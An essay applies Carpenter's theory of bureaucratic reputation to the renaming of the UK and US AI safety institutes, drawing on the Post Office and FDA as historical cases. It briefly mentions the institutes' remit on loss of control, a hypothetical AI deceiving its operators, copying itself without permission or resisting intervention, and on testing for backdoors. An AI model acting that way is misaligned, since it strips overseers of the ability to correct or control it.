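# Bureaucratic reputation theory and the renaming of the AI safety institutes

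## The two institutes and their successive names

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence systems and advises officials on their risks. The British body is the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both began in November 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. The UK body dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025, and the US body did so in June 2025. The US body changed its name again in October 2026.

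Bureaucratic reputation theory offers one way to think about such changes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed it from the history of American federal agencies. Its central claim is that an agency's freedom to act on its own judgement depends on what legislators, ministers, scientists, the firms it deals with and the wider public believe about it. A name is among the first things any of these groups learns about an agency. It is also easy to change, so it is hard to know how much to read into a new one.

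### What the two bodies do

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI policy. On its website, the institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and reports having over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In one study, it compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on the company's own servers. On cyber tasks, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months the institute had measured through most of 2025. Another study, published in *Science*, examined how conversational AI persuades people. The institute also researches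 safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) and control (limiting the damage if it does not).

The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, whose other work includes official time, reference materials, and weights and measures. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. It evaluates models for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign systems for back doors and hidden malicious behaviour. It also helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

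By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, several on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, NIST. The centre also helps build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with the company Scale AI. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help somebody make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and found that they were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. It also found that models mostly went on answering even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

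The centre's less visible work includes guidance. On 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for public comments on a draft about how evaluators should measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model beyond what that person already knows. NIST has also announced joint work between the two countries' bodies.

The American centre formally sits two levels down in the Commerce Department, but in practice its position has been shifting. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). At the time, in November 2026, the centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

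### Testing by consent

Neither body can compel a developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable models) to hand over a model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper with which the UK government founded its institute, says that the new body "is not a regulator", that it will not declare any system safe, and that it will have no responsibility for release decisions. It also says that the institute's research and evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading companies had already pledged priority access to the institute's predecessor, and the government promised to seek the same for the institute. The government seems to have succeeded, since the institute now advertises priority access to top models to recruits.

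The American arrangements are also voluntary. The centre signs agreements with developers, and those of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover evaluation before a model's public release, further assessment after it, and testing in classified settings. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order "encourages" developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. The order does not require this access. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

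The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A crash tester can also buy the car, whereas nobody can buy a closed model that its developer has not released. Evaluators can test some models without permission, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and the US centre has evaluated two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But a developer's consent gives evaluators access they could not otherwise have, above all time before launch and versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST says developers frequently supply. Those versions matter because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them.

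In return, the developer gets expertise, among other things. According to the British founding paper, only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because those need very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants to find out whether its model would help a weapons programme may therefore have nowhere better to ask. The drawbacks are lost time before a launch, commercial secrets in other people's hands, and the chance of an embarrassing result. Developers can also turn to private evaluation firms, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting, and whose access they can limit as they please.

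A body in this position depends on its reputation. If a developer comes to believe that the evaluators are incompetent, prone to leaks or out to cause trouble, it can stop cooperating, and the body cannot compel it to resume. This is an inference from the terms of the arrangement, and it probably understates the informal pressure a government can apply, since few companies want to refuse a president or a prime minister. The institutes also need a good reputation among the specialists they hire, who could earn more elsewhere and have to think the work worth doing, and among ministers, who have to think the money well spent. The British paper said that funding would continue for the rest of the decade provided the institute could show that it still needed it.

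### What the founders promised in 2023

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, presented the institute's founding paper to Parliament in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper described the institute as the first state-backed organisation "focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The phrase reflected the government's complaint that companies understood these systems and governments did not. Evaluations by the state were supposed to be publicly accountable and independent of commercial pressures, and the government wanted the institute to make its work available to the world.

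The institute was to evaluate advanced systems in four areas, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

The first area was dual-use capability, meaning the help a model could give criminals, propagandists or weapons makers. The second was societal impacts, where the government listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination, psychological effects, harm to privacy, manipulation, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. It proposed to build on the work of bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society. The third area, system safety and security, covered the weakness of existing safeguards and the theft of models. The last was loss of control, the possibility that a system might deceive its operators, copy itself without permission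 or resist attempts to intervene, until people could no longer constrain it.

So a single organisation took on both the chatbot that gives biased advice and the hypothetical system that escapes human control. Academics and campaigners tend to divide over which of these deserves attention, and Donelan's foreword to the founding paper acknowledged that some of the risks were "contentious and polarising". The planned research covered techniques for finding bias in training data, ways for the public to take part in decisions about how models are built, and capabilities that emerge unexpectedly. The institute would also house the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Civil society organisations and universities were to be partners, on the ground that companies too often kept advanced AI out of their reach. The paper also included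 the defence and national security community as a source of specialist expertise.

The Commerce Department announced the American institute the same week, on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and to help researchers evaluate emerging risks and known harms. It too was to work by agreement with companies.

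### The names in order

| Country | Name | Short form | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | none | April 2023 |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | none | September 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | AISI | November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | AISI | February 2025 |
| US | U.S. AI Safety Institute | US AISI | November 2023 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISI | June 2025 |
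| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CAISSI | October 2026 |

The first two names in the British sequence did not include the word "safety". They described the technology without specifying a purpose. A "foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that other products build on, and "frontier AI" means the most capable systems of the moment. The taskforce had several purposes. When it became the AI Safety Institute, the new body took over its research and evaluations, while the ministry kept the work of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. In this case, the name and the remit both became narrower. The founding paper uses only the later of the two taskforce names, even when referring to April 2023.

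The British institute kept its initials and web address when "Safety" in its name became "Security". The American renaming in 2025 changed both. The Commerce Department announced it on 3 June in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) and kept the centre inside NIST.

The October 2026 renaming is harder to date exactly. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as announced in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre was renamed afterwards, but NIST's own page for it carries no date. The new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, and NIST was using it in an official notice by 24 November. The new initials add only one letter,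 but the A and the I in the middle now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

### Safety, security and standards

In ordinary English, "safety" means freedom from harm, whatever the source. A bridge that falls down in a storm is unsafe even if nobody meant to damage it. "Security" implies protection against an adversary, as with locks, guards and passwords.

In 2023 the UK government's working definition of AI safety was understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. It covered deliberate and accidental harms of any kind, including social and economic ones, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. AI security meant only protecting AI systems themselves from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. The founding paper put both within the institute's scope. A terrorist's request for a chatbot's help with a toxin therefore fell under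 safety, because the terrorist would be using the model rather than attacking it.

"Security" in the institute's present name cannot have quite that narrow sense, because the institute's own list of tasks includes evaluating the risks that AI poses to national security and public safety. Here the word means protecting the country from threats, including those from AI. This covers most of what the 2023 paper called dual-use capability, along with the theft of models. Bias fits badly, because a recruitment tool that marks down women involves no adversary. Loss of control may or may not fit, depending on whether one counts a machine as an adversary.

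"Standards" are agreed ways of measuring or building something, so that one laboratory's results mean the same as another's and one firm's products work with the next firm's. They are usually voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding. The word does not refer to any harm. A standard may serve safety, as in the car crash example, or commerce, and often serves both. In NIST's February 2026 release, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the centre took up shared protocols for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as managing email or buying goods with little supervision. It worried that without such protocols companies would face a fragmented market and customers would hold back. The plan also included security, as a condition of adoption.

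"Super Intelligence" in the executive order covers, for now, exactly what "artificial intelligence" covers in existing federal law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). This makes it the most misleading of the terms for anyone who knows the research literature, where superintelligence usually means a system that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The order started a 60-day process for drafting a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. Until Congress does, CAISSI's subject is legally the same as CAISI's.

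The distinction between safety and security comes partly from English having a separate word for each. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, so "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" have the same literal Chinese translation.

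## Carpenter's theory of how agencies manage their reputations

An agency's name can affect its fortunes only through what people believe about the agency. Carpenter's study of such beliefs began with US federal agencies in the late nineteenth century. Congress controlled these agencies closely, yet a few of them started large programmes that no elected politician had designed. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) asked why the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to make their own policy while the Department of the Interior did not.

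Carpenter credits middle-ranking officials with what the agencies achieved. *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), a short post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet about his book, lists parcel post, the national forests and the agricultural extension service among the achievements of these bureau chiefs, who often succeeded despite an indifferent or hostile Congress. The theory has to explain how unelected officials could do this.

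### What a reputation consists of

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission that are embedded in a network of multiple audiences. An audience here is any group whose beliefs affect what the agency can do, from legislators to journalists.

Under this definition, a reputation exists in other people's minds, so an agency can influence it but not control it, and it may be false. Audiences may disagree, as when the same decision makes a drug regulator look careful to doctors and obstructive to manufacturers. Reputation also differs from popularity, since few people like tax inspectors, but the belief that inspectors catch cheats makes people pay their taxes.

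An agency gains most from being known for something that nobody else provides. Maor (2016), in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*, traces this point to Carpenter's 2001 book, where an agency might be known for its expertise, efficiency or moral protection. This matters because a politician who quarrels with one agency can hand its work to another that can do the same job.

Carpenter later divided reputation into four dimensions, which Rimkutė (2022) describes in a research review, *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*. An agency's performative reputation depends on whether it does its job competently and with enough vigour to make others comply. Its technical reputation depends on its expertise and the quality of its methods. Its legal-procedural reputation depends on whether it follows proper and fair processes, whatever the outcome. Its moral reputation depends on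 whether it protects people, shows compassion to those its decisions hurt, and behaves openly and honestly.

A single episode can improve an agency's reputation in some respects and damage it in others. Suppose a food regulator removes a contaminated product from the shops within a day. It has performed well, but scientists will think less of it if its laboratory named the wrong bacterium, and lawyers will think less of it if it never let the manufacturer reply. Parents may still admire it for protecting children while the facts were uncertain.

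### How reputation turns into freedom of action

For Carpenter, autonomy is more than discretion, which is the room for judgement that a law leaves to officials and that the legislature can take back. Autonomy comes from a source other than the law. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, cite Carpenter's definition, under which an agency is autonomous when it acts consistently on its own preferences, neither politicians nor organised interests want what it does, and they "either cannot or will not" overturn its actions. In practice "will not" matters more, since Congress can almost always cut a bureau's budget or abolish the bureau.

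The process begins with officials who want something different from what their superiors want, since otherwise they would only be obeying. The officials also need an organisation able to carry out their idea. They try it on a small scale, show that it works, and make sure that people outside government notice. If the trial goes well, several groups come to believe that the agency can do something they value and that no other body could do it as well.

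A politician who dislikes the programme could now bring policy closer to their own preference by overruling the agency. But doing so would sacrifice benefits that the public already credits to the agency's skill, and would anger the groups that support the programme. Carpenter thinks that either drawback may be enough to protect the agency. If the drawbacks outweigh the gain, the politician defers, without having changed their opinion or given up any legal power.

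The variety of these groups matters as well as their size. An agency with a single clientele looks like that clientele's captive, and a politician who owes the group nothing can attack the agency freely. Carpenter called the varied support that an autonomous agency needs a "coalition of esteem". He argued that the Post Office's supporters came from both parties, so no party leader could break them up by appealing to party loyalty. Carpenter and Krause later described the resulting relationship between an agency and its superiors as "transactional", meaning that the two sides negotiate, rather than the superiors giving instructions as in a textbook account.

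This mechanism is hard to observe because a legislature that leaves an agency alone may either fear the agency's supporters or like what the agency is doing. The long debate about Carpenter's best-known case, rural mail delivery, is largely about which of these was true.

### The Post Office and rural delivery

The Post Office was an unlikely place to find independent officials. Carpenter's *State Building through Reputation Building* (2001) reports that at several points in its history the department employed more Americans than any other organisation, public or private. According to a Richmond Fed history of rural delivery, it also had more patronage jobs, which went to party loyalists, than all other government departments combined, and it lost more than a million dollars a year in the 1880s. Around 77,000 of the political appointees were fourth-class postmasters, who ran small country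 post offices, often from their own shops, where the mail brought in customers.

Farm families had to travel to these offices to collect their letters. Free delivery to the farm would save them the journey and make many of the postmasters unnecessary. John Wanamaker, a Philadelphia department-store owner who became Postmaster General in 1889, ran early trials in villages and invited farm groups to petition Congress for more. In Carpenter's reading, these trials showed that the service could pay for itself. Wanamaker then asked for $6 million but did not get it, and he left office in 1893.

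The service started three years later. *Rural delivery*, an article from the letter carriers' union NALC, dates it to 1 October 1896, with five routes in Jefferson County, West Virginia, the Postmaster General's home state. Within days the department had extended the test to 44 routes. In 1898 August Machen, the official in charge of free delivery, told farmers that they must petition their member of Congress if they wanted a route. If the member endorsed the petition and the department judged the route feasible, the farmers got their carrier. Carpenter regards this as a masterstroke. Congress received a flood of demands from voters, and every new route added grateful households to the department's supporters. By 1901 the department felt able to propose closing fourth-class offices that carriers had made redundant, and Congress agreed.

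Carpenter also describes a moral side to the Post Office Department's reputation. Anthony Comstock, its special agent against obscenity, policed the mails for decades with the support of religious and temperance campaigners. The department's reputation for keeping fraud and obscenity out of the mail won it support from people who cared little about farm deliveries.

Independent evidence supports one early step in the argument, that the department became more capable. *Strengthening State Capacity*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses digitised postal records from more than 2,700 cities between 1875 and 1905. Civil service reform reached city post offices gradually, so the paper compares offices that had it with offices that did not yet. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors, had lower unit costs and handled more mail per worker. Staff turnover also fell,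 which is consistent with less political interference. These findings don't show who was in charge of rural delivery, since a more capable department would be equally useful to an autonomous official and to an interested Congress.

Samuel Kernell, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks Congress was in charge. He starts with Wanamaker's failure. Congress was eager to fund the trials in 1890 but ignored Wanamaker a year later, after the Democrats had won the House of Representatives and lost any interest in helping a prominent Republican. Wanamaker later complained that "the real boss of the department is Congress". After he left, Congress pushed for the trials and the department resisted. Congress voted $10,000 for a rural experiment in 1893, but Wanamaker's successor, Wilson Bissell, refused to carry it out. Congress doubled the sum, then doubled it again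 to $40,000, before the next Postmaster General gave in.

Carpenter argues that the department was autonomous, but Kernell thinks it was willingly doing what Congress had delegated to it. His best evidence is the distribution of the routes. With Michael McDonald, he compared congressional districts between 1895 and 1898 and estimated how many routes each kind of district received. A first-term Republican who had narrowly taken a seat from a Democrat and wanted to keep it got about 17, while a Democrat who had taken a seat from a Republican got one or two. During the 1902 campaign, an Indiana congressman warned Machen not to miss the start date for a new service, "as you value your life", because a delay would lose him hundreds of votes. Even the closure of the small post offices fits Kernell's account, since members of Congress wanted the savings without the postmasters' resentment, and it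 suited them to have the department close the offices.

Carpenter answered in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He disputes the order of events, arguing that Wanamaker's appeal of 1891 started the petitions and that they multiplied again only when Machen called for them in 1898. He says Bissell refused because Congress, which had already turned down the $6 million, offered so little money. He concedes more about the politics of the routes, remarking that appropriations stopped growing for some years after 1908 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted. But he denies that this hurts his theory, since in his view "bureaucrats are politicians of a sort", who build coalitions by handing out things that politicians value.

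The reply partly supports the claim. Officials do seem to have supplied much of the design and energy, and the petition rule looks like the work of people who understood their audiences. It is harder to believe that they could have defied a hostile Congress, because after 1896 the Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency and wanted the same thing as the department. The years when Congress and the department disagreed are a better test, and rural delivery stalled in those years. Even so, the programme eventually influenced politicians. *Delivering the Vote* (2016), a statistical study of the rollout, found that places with more routes spread their votes among more parties, and that their representatives moved towards rural opinion on matters such as temperance and immigration. This happened only in counties with newspapers, so the likely cause was the news the carriers brought.

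### The Food and Drug Administration

Carpenter's second major case, in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose standing comes largely from refusing to approve drugs. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's approval. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of its safety while the firm pressed her to hurry. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it. The press made Kelsey a heroine in 1962, and that autumn Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

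The thalidomide episode strengthened both the technical and moral dimensions of the FDA's reputation, because Kelsey had been right on the technical question and had protected children. It gave politicians a strong reason not to be seen weakening the agency. It also gave companies a reason to plan their trials around what the agency would accept, well before they asked it for anything.

The same reputation shapes how the FDA makes its decisions. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, but when the agency delays a useful drug, people may die without anyone connecting their deaths to the delay, unless an organised patient group does so publicly. An agency protecting its reputation should therefore move fastest where patients are organised and the press is watching. Maor includes Carpenter's 2002 study of patient groups, the media and FDA approvals among the findings that link concern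 for reputation to differences in how quickly drugs are approved.

A strong reputation can also make mistakes harder to correct. Withdrawing a drug amounts to admitting that the approval was wrong. Bertelli and Busuioc cite a review of Carpenter's book by John Ferejohn, who observes that the FDA puts companies through exacting tests before approval but has been very reluctant to withdraw drugs based on later evidence.

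Susan Moffitt's 2010 study of the FDA's advisory committees offers similar evidence. The agency may ask a panel of outside experts to discuss a new drug in public before it decides whether to approve it. Moffitt found that the drugs the FDA sent to these panels were riskier and more likely to run into safety problems later. Riskier drugs would be expected to bring more congressional hearings, yet the FDA was less likely to have to defend itself at a hearing over a drug it had taken to a panel. The study does not establish why. The panels may spread the blame, or they may improve decisions enough that Congress has less to complain about.

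### When audiences want different things

Agencies with several audiences usually face conflicting demands. Patients want drugs approved quickly, while relatives of people harmed by a drug want caution. Ministers want support for their policies, while professional colleagues want honest analysis even when it embarrasses a minister. Rimkutė's review concludes that agencies rank these demands, responding to the threats that could do the most damage, particularly those aimed at a weakness, and not to others.

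One response is to emphasise a single dimension. Rimkutė and Busuioc studied which sides of their reputation European Union agencies stressed in their communications over time. They found that the agencies relied mostly on technical and performative claims, which remained dominant even as the agencies aged and made a wider range of claims. An EU agency has no voters of its own, and expertise is probably the safest claim it can make to 27 governments that disagree about values.

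Agencies can also manage their reputations by saying nothing. Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom examined how Israel's banking regulator responded to criticism in the press. It tended to stay silent on matters where its reputation was strong, and to respond on core parts of its work where its reputation was weaker or still forming. In later work on the same regulator, they found that its response also varied with the accusation. It tended to deny being too strict, but was more likely to admit a problem when critics called it too lenient, though it mostly blamed others. An agency's silence may therefore reflect confidence rather than embarrassment, depending on how secure the agency feels on the subject.

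Two European agencies came under heavy pressure over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In 2015 cancer specialists at the World Health Organization classed it as probably carcinogenic, whereas the European Food Safety Authority judged it unlikely to cause cancer. Campaigners accused the authority of relying on industry's work. Rimkutė found that the authority fought back in public. In 2017 its director described the accusations as part of "an orchestrated campaign". The European Chemicals Agency, which also assessed glyphosate, was more conciliatory. One of its officials told Rimkutė that it had published far more information than usual and tried to make sure everyone was heard. Both agencies still presented themselves as technical bodies and left questions of value to politicians.

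Agencies may also tell different audiences different things, and vagueness helps because each group can then see what it hopes to see. Bertelli and Busuioc distinguish the claims an agency makes to its political superiors from those it makes to outside groups. It tells its superiors that it alone has the skill to reach the result they want, and it tells outside groups that it is their champion inside government. The agency can maintain both claims until somebody compares them.

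The most troubling response is to change the work itself. George Krause and Kevin Corder tested this on economic forecasts, which can later be checked for accuracy. They compared forecasts by two US bodies, the Social Security Administration and the Office of Management and Budget, which works directly for the president and has less stable staffing. Presidents usually like optimistic forecasts, and the less stable office produced more optimistic long-range figures. Krause and Corder argue that stable agencies expect to be around when errors come to light, so they protect their reputation for competence, while less stable agencies give less weight to that future damage and yield to political pressure.

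### Measuring what people believe

Most of these studies infer concern for reputation from what agencies do. Measuring reputation directly means asking the audiences. Rimkutė cites two surveys, one by Danbee Lee and Gregg Van Ryzin and the other by Sjors Overman, Busuioc and Matthew Wood. Both use standard questions about an agency and statistical checks that the answers are consistent with one another. The second measures several dimensions separately, so a researcher can find an agency that people consider expert but unfair. Other teams have trained software to recognise the four dimensions in text, which shows what an agency wants people to believe, but only the surveys measure whether people believe it.

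In an experiment, Saar Alon-Barkat and Gilad showed citizens familiar symbols of public organisations and measured their attitudes. The symbols improved those attitudes and could offset people's experience of poor performance. Since the effect depended on familiarity, an agency that adopts a new symbol can expect less benefit.

Autonomy is even harder to measure. In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon split it into the ability to form goals independently and the capacity to act on them effectively. The split is useful because an agency can have one without the other. A well-funded laboratory that does exactly what its minister wants has capacity but no goals of its own, while a group of principled officials without staff or money has its own goals but no capacity to act on them.

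### The objection from democracy

Bertelli and Busuioc argue that if a reputation protects officials from elected politicians, it also protects them from voters. Legislators oversee agencies partly because they gain votes by responding to complaints. An admired agency attracts few complaints, and a legislator who goes after it anyway may offend its supporters, so checks after the event weaken. Controls set in advance, such as procedures imposed by law, also weaken, because the agency can build a new coalition that wants something different from what the legislators who passed the law wanted.

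Bertelli and Busuioc doubt that agencies' reputations are reliably accurate, and offer the UK's Financial Services Authority as an example. Before the financial crisis, governments and foreign regulators admired its "light touch" supervision of banks. The crisis showed that the authority had badly underestimated the risks, and the government abolished it. Until then, few people had a reason to look closely, partly because of its good reputation.

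Secrecy can have a similar effect even when the public doesn't admire the agency. Bertelli and Busuioc draw on Amy Zegart's finding that congressional oversight of the US intelligence agencies is weak because few voters or interest groups follow the subject. Legislators therefore get little credit for overseeing these agencies.

Defenders of reputation reply that audiences also constrain agencies, because an official who depends on the good opinion of scientists, firms and the public cannot do as he pleases. They add that politicians often defer because the agency has persuaded them, and that an official who changes a superior's mind by being right has not usurped the superior's authority. Agencies that learn from long experience may also make better policy than a legislature would. A deserved reputation can even help overseers identify which agencies they can safely leave alone.

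Bertelli and Busuioc accept much of this, including the evidence of better policy, but they object that an agency's audiences, such as scientists, trade associations and campaign groups, may be numerous and varied without resembling the electorate. They think reputation serves democracy only where those audiences are closer to the voters than politicians are, which they consider a narrow possibility. This seems right as a criticism of the idea that many audiences add up to the public. It is weaker as a description of agencies in general, because it applies most strongly to agencies with the strongest reputations, and most agencies have much weaker ones.

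### What the theory leaves unexplained

A new agency has little history on which to build a reputation. Its staff may be capable, but it has had no time to prove them indispensable or to gather supporters who would make overruling it politically harmful for a minister. The AI institutes, which date from 2023, are in roughly this position. Carpenter's reply to Kernell cites David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's finding that 79% of the laws by which Congress delegated power between 1947 and 1992 gave it to agencies that already existed. Carpenter uses the figure against models which assume that a legislature creates an agency and empowers it at the same moment. It is also a reminder that his theory fits established agencies best, because they have something to bargain with.

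The theory is still of some use for understanding an agency's early years. Maor recalls Philip Selznick's argument from the 1950s that when leaders are defining an organisation's mission, one of their critical decisions is which clientele or allies to choose. This suggests that a young agency will spend much of its effort courting audiences. Courting audiences does not make an agency autonomous, however, and Krause and Corder's study of forecasters suggests that an unstable agency will often give its superiors what they ask for. If a minister imposes a change and the agency defends it in public, it may sound just like an agency managing its own reputation.

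Another difficulty is that agencies have many possible audiences. Almost any decision pleases one of them, so an analyst can always claim that the agency was trying to impress that group. Rimkutė acknowledges that researchers still know little about how agencies choose between incompatible demands. To show that reputation explains a decision, rather than fitting a story to it afterwards, a researcher has to identify which audience mattered and why, then find evidence that officials were thinking about it.

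Maor adds that people may confuse an agency with the person who runs it. A famous director can give an agency a good reputation that it has not earned, and the agency can lose that reputation when the director leaves. The four dimensions describe organisations and do not obviously account for this.

Finally, the mechanism works only if politicians lose something by attacking a respected agency. Bertelli and Busuioc note that populist leaders win their supporters' approval by showing contempt for established authority. An expert agency's good reputation may therefore give such leaders a reason to attack it.

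## The renamings as a bid to stay credible with new audiences

In 2025 both institutes were young and easy to abolish. The British one was 15 months old when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it, and the American one was 19 months old when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did the same. Neither had its own law to protect it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, the British institute exists only by ministerial decision and would have no successor if it lost political support.

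The reputational explanation of the renamings starts from this weakness. On this account, "safety" had come to offend people who could close the institutes, and a new word gave the institutes a chance to keep both those people's confidence and most of the institutes' work. Nobody appears to have applied Carpenter's theory to either institute in print, so the explanation is an inference from the theory and from what officials and their critics said.

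### The coalition behind "safety"

The word "safety" was useful in 2023 because different groups could find their own concerns in it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces how the term widened. From the mid-2000s it referred mainly to keeping hypothetical superintelligent systems under control and beneficial. Machine learning researchers later used it for accidents in ordinary systems, and treated protection against attackers as a separate but related field. Others applied it to almost any harm, including cyberattacks and disinformation. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, used the broad sense when he said, as The Independent recalled, that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

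In the United States, groups with very different interests supported an institute with "safety" in its name. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* reports that more than 45 organisations asked senators in July 2024 to make the American institute permanent. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the technology trade association ITI led the signatories, who included Amazon, IBM, Carnegie Mellon University, the Free Software Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Senators from both parties sponsored the bill. The signatories warned that without the institute the country might lose its lead to others that were developing metrics, definitions and standards for AI. Companies could support an "AI Safety Institute" as a source of standards, while campaigners supported it as a protection against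 harm.

Opponents could choose their own meaning too. MeriTalk reported that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said the bill would write into law "a radical AI Safety Institute". He also objected to NIST guidance that listed misinformation and the amplification of historical and social biases among the risks of AI. The newsletter Transformer reported that the committee adopted his amendment against federal guidance asking for AI systems to be "designed in an equitable way". A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a different criticism. FedScoop's *Kratsios* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and lost its way by running "x-risk evals", tests for threats to humanity's existence.

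Cruz objected to the politics of bias and Kratsios to speculation about catastrophe. Lutnick added a third complaint in the Commerce Department's statement announcing the new American name, saying that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security for too long. An institute with "safety" in its name attracted all three objections, regardless of what its staff were testing.

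### What each audience wanted

The table shows what the main audiences probably wanted from an institute in each year, and which of Carpenter's four dimensions mattered most to them. The entries for governments, developers and civil society draw on public statements. Those for security agencies and allied governments are inferred, mostly from what ministers offered them.

| Audience | Dimension that weighed most | Wanted in 2023 | Wanted in 2025 | Word that suited it in 2025 |
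|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ministers | Performative | Early warning of surprises, and a leading role for Britain | Economic growth, and protection from crime and hostile states | Security |
| The White House | Moral under Biden, performative under Trump | Standards for safe AI, and research on known harms | Help for American companies, with no hint of regulation | Standards |
| Legislators | Legal-procedural | A clear remit, and no regulation by stealth | The same, and in Britain an account of where work on bias would go | Security in Britain, standards in the US |
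| Developers | Technical | Competent testers who kept commercial secrets | The same, and a single point of contact in government | Standards or security |
| Security agencies | Technical | People who understood the newest models | Joint work on weapons, hacking and crime | Security |
| Allied governments | Technical | Shared findings about risks that cross borders | Tests of models from any country | Security |
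| Civil society | Moral | Scrutiny of bias, privacy and manipulation | The same | Safety |
| Academic and safety researchers | Technical and moral | Open research, including on loss of control | The same | Safety |

The first two rows changed most because elections had put different people in those offices. Labour took power in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Civil society groups in 2025 still wanted the kind of scrutiny that the UK government had described in 2023, when it also suggested that the institute could support a process for the public to report harms from AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that the British change worried him (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The fact-checking charity Full Fact called it "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI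 Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

Some of the original supporters adjusted their language before the American institute changed its name. On 10 March 2025 eight trade associations and advocacy groups wrote to Lutnick to defend NIST against cuts. In *Advancing American AI Leadership* (i2Coalition, 2025), they accepted "a security-focused approach" and emphasised standards, economic growth and competition with other countries. They did not use the word "safety", although two of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, had asked for a permanent AI Safety Institute eight months earlier. The letter concerns NIST as a whole and never mentions the institute, so it is only indirect evidence that people who wanted NIST's AI work to survive were choosing words they thought the new commerce secretary would tolerate.

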